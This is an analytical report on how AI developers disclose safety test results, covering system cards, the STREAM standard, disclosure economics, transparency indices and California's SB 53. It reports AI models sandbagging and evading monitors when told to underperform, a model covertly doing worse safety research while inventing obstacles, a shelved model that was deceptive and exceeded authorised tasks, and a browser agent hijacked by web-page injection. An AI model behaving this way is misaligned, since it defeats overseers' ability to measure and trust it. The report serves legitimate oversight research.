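Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports a test of how well a version of the model without safeguards could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the targets were already simulated before Anthropic saw the score, and a reader may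 wonder whether the company would have objected to them if the score had been reassuring.

The exercise with Mythos 5.2 gave mixed results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of 16 participants who worked on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought they could not have completed it in the 16 hours available without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model kept making errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion but asked what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

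Some conclusions depend on an earlier system card. When Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, it relied partly on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1 and on weaknesses that the two shared. This approach is efficient, and each comparison may be fair, but small improvements can add up to a large one. Readers therefore need to know how far the model is from the threshold as well as from the previous model.

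Companies can change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. The Sonnet 5 card had already described CB-2 as the ability to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, arguably a higher bar than giving "significant help" to a capable team. Anyone comparing conclusions from different months should check that the company used the same definition.

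Wording matters most when a model is close to a threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic should have judged Mythos 5.2 to have crossed the relevant threshold. With an estimate this close to 2, whether the threshold was crossed may depend on how one interprets "sustained" and "AI-attributable".

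A clear layout can show readers which results counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the biological tests used to assess its "High" threshold from those used for "Critical", and puts purely informative results under another heading. The outcome for each danger is a single word, so two models with the same label may still differ a lot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol both received "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology and chemistry, but only Astra received "High" for AI self-improvement.

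Evidence from outside the tests can also change a conclusion. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. This seems right, but it means readers can't work out the risk rating from the scores in the card.

METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.2 findings that appears in Anthropic's system card, Anthropic then had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR explains this at the top of its own copy of the summary. Readers should know about this arrangement, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic softened anything.

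Companies also revise cards after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected Astra's scores on a health test, which it had configured wrongly, and removed a chart it thought confusing. It recorded these changes in a dated log. Without such a log, two people could accurately quote different figures from the same card.

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned requirements like these into a checklist for chemical and biological tests. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

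- why the test is relevant to a threat, with an example question and answer
- how the test works and who or what grades it
- which version of the model the testers used, with what safeguards and what elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how humans performed, or another comparison if a human one isn't practical
- what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them

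Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders, and others only to tests with automated ones. The standard measures how well a company describes a test, so a clear description of a poor test could get full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reported its tests. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the card satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and invited the companies to object. If a company withheld something as sensitive, it could still get credit by having a third party vouch for the missing detail.

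OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. On versions of the same virology test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind did the reverse.

Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was performing at an expert's level. One comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, which makes their score look worse than it should.

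The analysis grouped the criteria into 23 items. At least one card fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No card met the other seven. None gave an example question from a test, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Companies may have worried about helping attackers, revealing commercial secrets or letting test questions leak into training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the dangerous details removed, and showing the full elicitation method to an outsider who can vouch for it.

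These findings have limits. They cover only three cards, which the companies wrote before STREAM existed, and all three analysts had helped to write the standard. The analysts accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

The 2026 cards supply some of what STREAM asks for. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic states which threat each biological test addresses and how many people took part in the human comparison for the RNA task. It also reports testing several versions of the model, including one without safeguards. OpenAI separates its tests by threshold, which makes it easier to see how it reached its biology rating. But there seems to be no published STREAM score for a later card, so it is uncertain how much the cards have improved overall. Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2 suggests that in November 2026 readers still could not tell what result would have changed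 Anthropic's conclusion.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can make a result misleading even if the company reports everything STREAM asks for. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or it may hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the published score would make the model look safer than it is.

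AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that the model was sure, or that it changed its behaviour in all those cases. The figure is not directly comparable with the 29% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic used different tests and examined the model's internal activity.

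The figure does show how little evidence a clean result might provide. Suppose a model has no failures in 300 runs but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only 12 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. Zero failures in 12 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%, compared with 1% for 300 runs. This calculation is pessimistic because it ignores the other 288 runs. They would count fully if suspicion made no difference to behaviour, or if the model was just as suspicious in real use.

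The second possibility looks doubtful for at least one model. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being tested much more often than earlier models and that, judging by its internal activity, it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company nonetheless concluded that evaluation awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects", but said the trend deserved close attention. In its August risk report, it argued that the risk was low but listed as one limitation of this argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

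Anthropic has tried to measure the effect directly by suppressing patterns of internal activity that seem to represent the thought of being tested, then checking whether the model behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview card, summarises one such experiment. With the patterns suppressed, the model cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

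This supports Anthropic's view that the effect is modest, at least for that model. It also shows that the ordinary misuse scores were somewhat too favorable. However, suppressing a pattern may change other things about the model or fail to remove all of its suspicion.

OpenAI counts cases of what it calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It uses "oversight gaming" for the more serious cases, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test less meaningful. OpenAI revised this part of the Astra card to stress that the count covers only what the model writes down.

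That limitation is becoming more important. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. If a future model wrote down fewer suspicions, it might have fewer, or it might have stopped writing them down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

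Apollo Research, one of the outside groups whose tests of Astra's alignment appear in OpenAI's card, has argued for deeper access to models as one response. An evaluator who sees only a model's actions can't tell whether it behaved well because it suspected a test. With access to the model's full reasoning, the evaluator could count how often it voiced suspicion. Access to its internal activity would let the evaluator repeat experiments like Anthropic's without relying on the company's account. Earlier versions of the model might show when in training the suspicion appeared. The case for this access seems strong, although companies have security and commercial reasons to limit it. Deeper access would help evaluators measure the problem, but they would still need tests that a model can't tell from ordinary work.

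Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks should be harder for a model to recognise as a test, and the large number makes rare failures easier to find. But OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and the results include only the misbehaviour that the monitors detected.

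## What companies publish when they are free to choose

Some laws have required safety disclosures since 2026, but much of what AI companies publish about their tests is still voluntary. An argument from economics suggests that voluntary disclosure should work rather well. If people treat silence as a bad sign, a company with a decent result will publish it to avoid being mistaken for one with a poor result, and soon almost every company will have published. Two 1981 papers make versions of this argument, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both are about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, and AI companies are in a similar position.

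### Why silence should unravel

Imagine every company has tested its model and has a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants the public to rate its model as highly as possible.

At first the public assumes that a silent company is average and gives it a 50. Every company that scored more than 50 therefore gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones all have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so the public lowers its guess to 25. A company that scored 40 benefited from a guess of 50 but would be underrated at 25, so it publishes too. The average of the silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

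Boyan Jovanovic showed in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) that the process stops early if disclosure itself hurts the company. Suppose the staff time, lost secrets or bad headlines that come with publishing hurt a company as much as losing 10 points. Let *t* be the score below which companies stay silent. The silent companies then average *t*/2, and a company with a score of exactly *t* does equally well either way, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20. A company that scored 19 would be left with the equivalent of 9 if it published, but would be taken for a 10 if it stayed silent. If the loss were 25 points, half of all companies would stay silent.

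Ronald Dye found another obstacle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Publishing may cost nothing, but some companies have no results to publish, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Suppose that out of 100 companies only 50 have tested their models. The 50 untested companies have to stay silent, and their models would have averaged 50. Tested companies with scores below *t* hide among them. There are *t*/2 of these, with an average score of *t*/2. A company with a score of exactly *t* is indifferent when the average of everyone who is silent is also *t*:

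(50 × 50 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (50 + *t*/2) = *t*

This simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. About 21 of the 50 tested companies withhold their results, and the public rates them at 41 although their average score is about 21. The public also rates the untested companies at 41, which is slightly too low. A company in this position benefits from testing in private, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

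The figures 20 and 41 in this model are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many points an AI company loses by disclosing or what share of companies have run a given test. The model also treats safety as a single number, but a company that can choose among dozens of tests can publish the flattering results without lying. It assumes a suspicious public too, but most people never notice that a system card is missing, so a company loses little with them by leaving it out.

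Still, if the model is roughly right, companies with good results should publish, companies with poor results should stay quiet, and it should be hard to tell the quiet ones with poor results from companies that never tested.

### Who publishes and who stays silent

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) shows a similar pattern. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in the two domains most relevant to disclosure.

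| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- |

Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. The four that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores. (xAI had answered it for every earlier edition.) This pattern fits the unravelling argument, but the low scores are partly a direct result of not answering. One of the indicators is whether the company answered, and the graders have less to credit when it didn't.

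Risk assessment is the domain closest to safety testing, covering tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials with human participants and testing by outsiders. Information sharing is less relevant than its name suggests. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks in this domain even if it published all its test results.

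The graders also faced the problem in Dye's model. The institute says it could not verify companies' claims, and that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment may mean that DeepSeek hardly tests its models, or that it tests them and says little about it. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, and not every expert graded every domain, so small differences between companies shouldn't be taken too seriously.

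Companies can avoid criticism by disclosing less. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, reporting that some outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins. None of the other eight companies received that recommendation, though some of them may also use models broadly before outside testing is complete, without having disclosed it.

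The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with evidence up to 8 November 2025, already placed most of the industry far behind the leaders on "basic transparency and governance obligations". The leaders have not pulled further ahead since. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, while Meta rose to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### Disclosure in general and disclosure of tests

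Other measures of transparency put the companies in a quite different order. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM scored highest, with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but we can't infer from this that they became more secretive about safety or published fewer safety tests. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators between the two editions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Only about ten of the 100 indicators concern risks, safety tests and safeguards within the model. The rest cover subjects such as training data, water use, the pay of data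 workers and the number of users. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish some test results but tend to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work, such as the code and prompts. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, although a model that has seen the questions in training may get an inflated score.

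Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, were in the exact middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one. This seems more realistic than the model, in which a company always wants to look better than it does. Coming last attracts press coverage, but few people would choose a chatbot because its maker ranked third rather than seventh in a transparency index.

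The three companies at the top of the ranking mainly sell to other businesses, whose purchasing departments ask questions and can choose another supplier. This fits the idea that disclosure depends on the audience, though the evidence comes from only three companies. They may also have put more effort into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports for it scored considerably higher, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

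Companies do seem to disclose more when asked. Fourteen developers submitted reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and the researchers concluded that the index, together with other pressures, was driving improvement. According to Wan and colleagues, companies in that round disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The improvement depended on companies' continued cooperation, which was voluntary.

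### Products built on somebody else's model

A system card describes a model, but people increasingly use agents, which also have tools, memory and permission to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent from public documents and demonstrations, and gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four replies were substantive.

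The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies reported scores on tests of ability for nine agents, often without safety results.

The researchers deliberately counted only what developers had published about the agent, not about the model inside it. Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which do have system cards, so part of a product may have been safety-tested even where the agent's entry is blank. The researchers didn't run any tests themselves. The paper gives 227 blank fields out of 1,350, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 198.

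Even so, a card for the underlying model leaves out a lot. Leon Staufer, who led the work, told the University of Cambridge that behaviour critical to safety comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from the model. Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a web browser that carries out tasks with very little supervision once a user has assigned them. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it. Its users learned in 2025 from outside security researchers that text on a malicious web page could make it carry out an attacker's commands.

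### A count of Chinese releases

The lowest figures come from China. SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813.

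*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that results for sixteen releases appeared only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine documents that were ready by launch, four described how the model behaves and three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of dangerous abilities. No results were published for 93% of models trained to reason at length, which are usually more capable.

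The 3.6% figure is striking but hard to interpret. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each (857 in total), and many of those must be small variants or old models that nobody would have expected to come with a safety report, especially in 2021. American companies also release minor versions without a card, so a fair comparison would count their releases the same way. Counting only each company's best model each year would be more informative.

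Both accounts point out that the developers may have tested their models without publishing the results. There is some evidence of testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. CAICT found high risks in some models but doesn't name them in most of the results it has reported. Customers can learn from these results that some Chinese models have serious weaknesses, but not whether to avoid DeepSeek's.

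When a developer publishes its model's weights, outsiders can run some of the safety tests it did not report. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that Z.ai had reported no results on the security of GLM-5.2 as an agent, and ran its own tests of how easily an attacker could hijack the model. Such testing takes skilled people and happens after the model has been released.

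### Late and missing cards

Three disputes in 2025 involved large companies that had tested their models but were slow to publish the results, or at first didn't publish them. The companies' explanations matter because each offers an innocent reason for not publishing promptly.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Early in April it told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model by then. A short card appeared in mid-April, but several experts complained that it contained too little to tell whether Google was keeping its promises. Google published a longer technical report in June, and in November it released the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched the model.

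OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reading of the industry's promises was defensible, because the White House commitments exempted any model that was not the most powerful available, and OpenAI already had stronger ones. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than its predecessors, and developers were going to build products on it. In May OpenAI opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, with scores for several models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI chose which tests to include, and the scores alone don't show how it reached its conclusions.

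xAI's Grok 4 is the clearest case of the three. xAI presented it on 9 July 2025 as one of the most capable models in the world, so the company could hardly say that it was experimental or behind the frontier. There was no card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI was also critical. Both worked for competitors, and Barak's employer had left out a card of its own three months earlier, but neither fact makes the complaint wrong. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

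That reply ruled out the innocent explanation that xAI had no results to publish. Once outsiders know that a company has results, its silence starts to look more like Grossman's and Milgrom's case than Dye's. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It is impossible to say whether suspicion prompted this, since xAI was also updating its safety framework at the time. A year later, the experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute still found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including a lack of data on how well its models could do AI research.

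A card published six weeks late is much better than none for a researcher studying how models develop, but it is of little use to someone who had to decide on launch day whether to connect the model to a company's email.

### Long cards and short ones

The large American companies now usually publish a card when they launch a model. Some cards are very long, such as Anthropic's 210-page card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but page count is a poor guide to how open a card is.

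Anthropic's card has more pages on ordinary work such as coding than on chemical and biological weapons. It also covers two products and has chapters on subjects, such as the model's possible welfare, that OpenAI treats differently or not at all. To find out which company says more about biological weapons, a reader would have to compare only the pages on that subject.

Even then, the number of pages is a poor guide to whether the important facts are there. Reed and colleagues found neither the example question nor the account of what would have changed the company's mind in any of their three cards, though each would have fitted on half a page. A company can add charts and background with little effort, but a sentence such as "we finished this test two days before release" tells a reader more than the charts do and may embarrass the company.

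Long cards help specialists, who can find details that a summary would leave out, but they also make a bad result easier to overlook. A layout that shows which results counted towards a threshold probably helps more than another 50 pages would.

A fixed list of questions is better for comparing companies than the length of what they publish, because it shows what is missing. Its weakness is that all the questions tend to count equally. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, gives a company one point each for disclosing how much water it used in training and for disclosing its tests for risk.

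### Bad news that companies publish anyway

Some of the most useful documents that companies published in 2026 were unflattering to them. On 4 November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its own model GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, the company gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

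The finding was awkward for OpenAI, because the company wants to use its models for safety research and its monitors had mostly missed the problem. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, but it couldn't identify the exact cause. It linked the poor work to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and conceded that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. No rule clearly required OpenAI to publish these findings, at least in such detail.

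Anthropic has published similar accounts of how Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview misbehaved. Such disclosure isn't limited to the companies with the best grades. Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall from the Future of Life Institute, but one of the experts credited it with "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning how inclined its models are to act against their instructions or their users' interests. The experts also thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

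The economic model doesn't explain this behaviour well. In the simplest version, companies publish poor scores only because silence would make them look even worse. Once publishing has drawbacks or some companies have no results, those with the lowest scores do better to keep quiet. Real companies have other reasons to publish poor results. Many of their researchers came from universities and want to publish. Rivals may have the same problem and may know how to fix it. A secret that hundreds of employees share may come out anyway, leaving the company to explain both the problem and the silence. A more calculating reason is that people are more likely to believe a company when it says a model is safe if it has admitted some faults, though none of these motives makes a finding less useful.

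Outsiders can't tell from these examples how often companies choose to publish damaging results, because they can't count the ones left unpublished. OpenAI's report also came out about two months after Astra's release, when customers had already adopted the model. Publishing a bad result before launch, when it could still reduce sales, would be stronger evidence of the company's candour.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but shelved it. The public learned of this on 28 September from a Wall Street Journal story, which Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it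 was authorised to do.

OpenAI seems to have done what critics of AI companies ask for. It tested a model, didn't like the results and gave up a launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But a system card normally accompanies a release, so the better a company is at stopping bad models, the less the public may learn about what was wrong with them. A researcher at another company can't learn from a press summary which tests the model failed, by how much, or what in its training might have caused this.

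Those details would have been useful when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few weeks later. A model that passes a test that its predecessor failed may behave better, or it may just be better at passing the test. The predecessor's full results are among the first things an outsider would want to see to tell the difference.

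## What the law requires companies to publish

OpenAI didn't have to publish the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra because it shelved the model. If it had released the model, California law would almost certainly have required it to publish at least a summary. Three laws matter most for frontier models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the European Union's AI Act. The two American laws require companies to publish a short account of their safety tests. The European law requires them to give a regulator a much more detailed account, but the public may see little of it.

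### Who has to comply with SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is about a quarter of California's limit but above the 10^25 limit at which the EU's strictest rules begin. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, also count towards the total and could push the model over California's limit.

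Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a leading model, because companies keep the figures secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. SB 53 doesn't require them to publish the total. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, how easily outsiders could verify which models and companies the law covers.

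Most of the law applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish a transparency report, but the report only has to give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, build a model as capable as the leading companies' and release it without publishing any safety results.

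The legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might need further legislation later. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, however. The first version of the RAISE Act to pass New York's legislature instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing, which would have covered a well-funded start-up with no customers.

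### The framework

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, its protection of model weights and its handling of risks from internal deployment. The company chooses the thresholds and decides how strong the safeguards should be.

The company must then comply with the framework it has written. If it doesn't, it can be fined, which was not the case under the Seoul commitments. But the state will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise as vague as some of those that Stelling and colleagues found. A company can also remove a promise it regrets, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

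### The transparency report

The transparency report is due before a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

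A system card that contains this information is enough.

The law deals fairly well with late and missing cards, at least for models and companies above its limits. xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 would now be a violation. Google could no longer explain a missing card by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, because under the law a company deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it. The main exception is access for developing or evaluating the model. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would now depend on how much computing went into it, not on whether OpenAI had a better one. Even the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview looks like deployment, since the partners used the model for real security work.

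Companies still have some control over when they publish a new report, because each one explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need one.

Companies have much more control over the contents of these reports. A company could arguably comply in one paragraph, by writing that it assessed the model for weapons, hacking and loss of control, that the model stayed below every threshold, that one outside group ran some tests, and that the company followed its framework. SB 53 requires summaries, so the company can leave out the full results, the number of runs, the human comparison and the details of elicitation. Such a report would fail most of the STREAM criteria.

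California's law doesn't require outside testing. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the company can report that. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, which gave the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a mid-2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no such requirement, and California returned to auditing in separate legislation in 2026. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators weakened the bill in late August 2025 and again by 5 September. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, after 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition.

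The summaries need to cover only catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
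- evaded the control of its developer or user

A model that flatters vulnerable users or deletes their files would normally fall outside this definition. The companies' 2023 promises covered more subjects, including bias and fairness.

The leading companies' cards contain far more than the law requires, so the law probably matters most for companies that used to publish late or not at all. The law only partly removes the disadvantage of being frank, because a rival can still publish just one paragraph.

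### False statements and fines

SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This ban could matter more than the list of required contents. Suppose a company tests a model for weapons skills in 20 ways, the model crosses the threshold in one of them, and the report mentions only the other 19. Every sentence might be true, but the state could argue that the report was misleading. The company might reply that it honestly thought the omitted result came from a faulty test. A court would need unpublished records to decide who was right.

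A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under section 22757.15 of California's *Business and Professions Code* (Public.Law). Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. The section sets no fine for smaller developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to them.

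A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. It is unlikely to deter a company that would lose more by delaying a launch. Watchdogs have already reported some alleged violations, and the bad publicity may worry such a company more than the fine.

### What California learns in private

SB 53 requires no public report on a model during internal deployment. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a public-records request.

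Three months between summaries is a long time in AI development. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card six weeks after wide internal use began, so a quarterly summary could have reached the state after the worst incidents had happened and Anthropic had told the public about them.

The duty also covers only assessments that a company has made. The company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, but the company largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. The office receives a summary, and the provisions on these summaries don't expressly allow it to demand the full assessment.

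Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without any injury, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.

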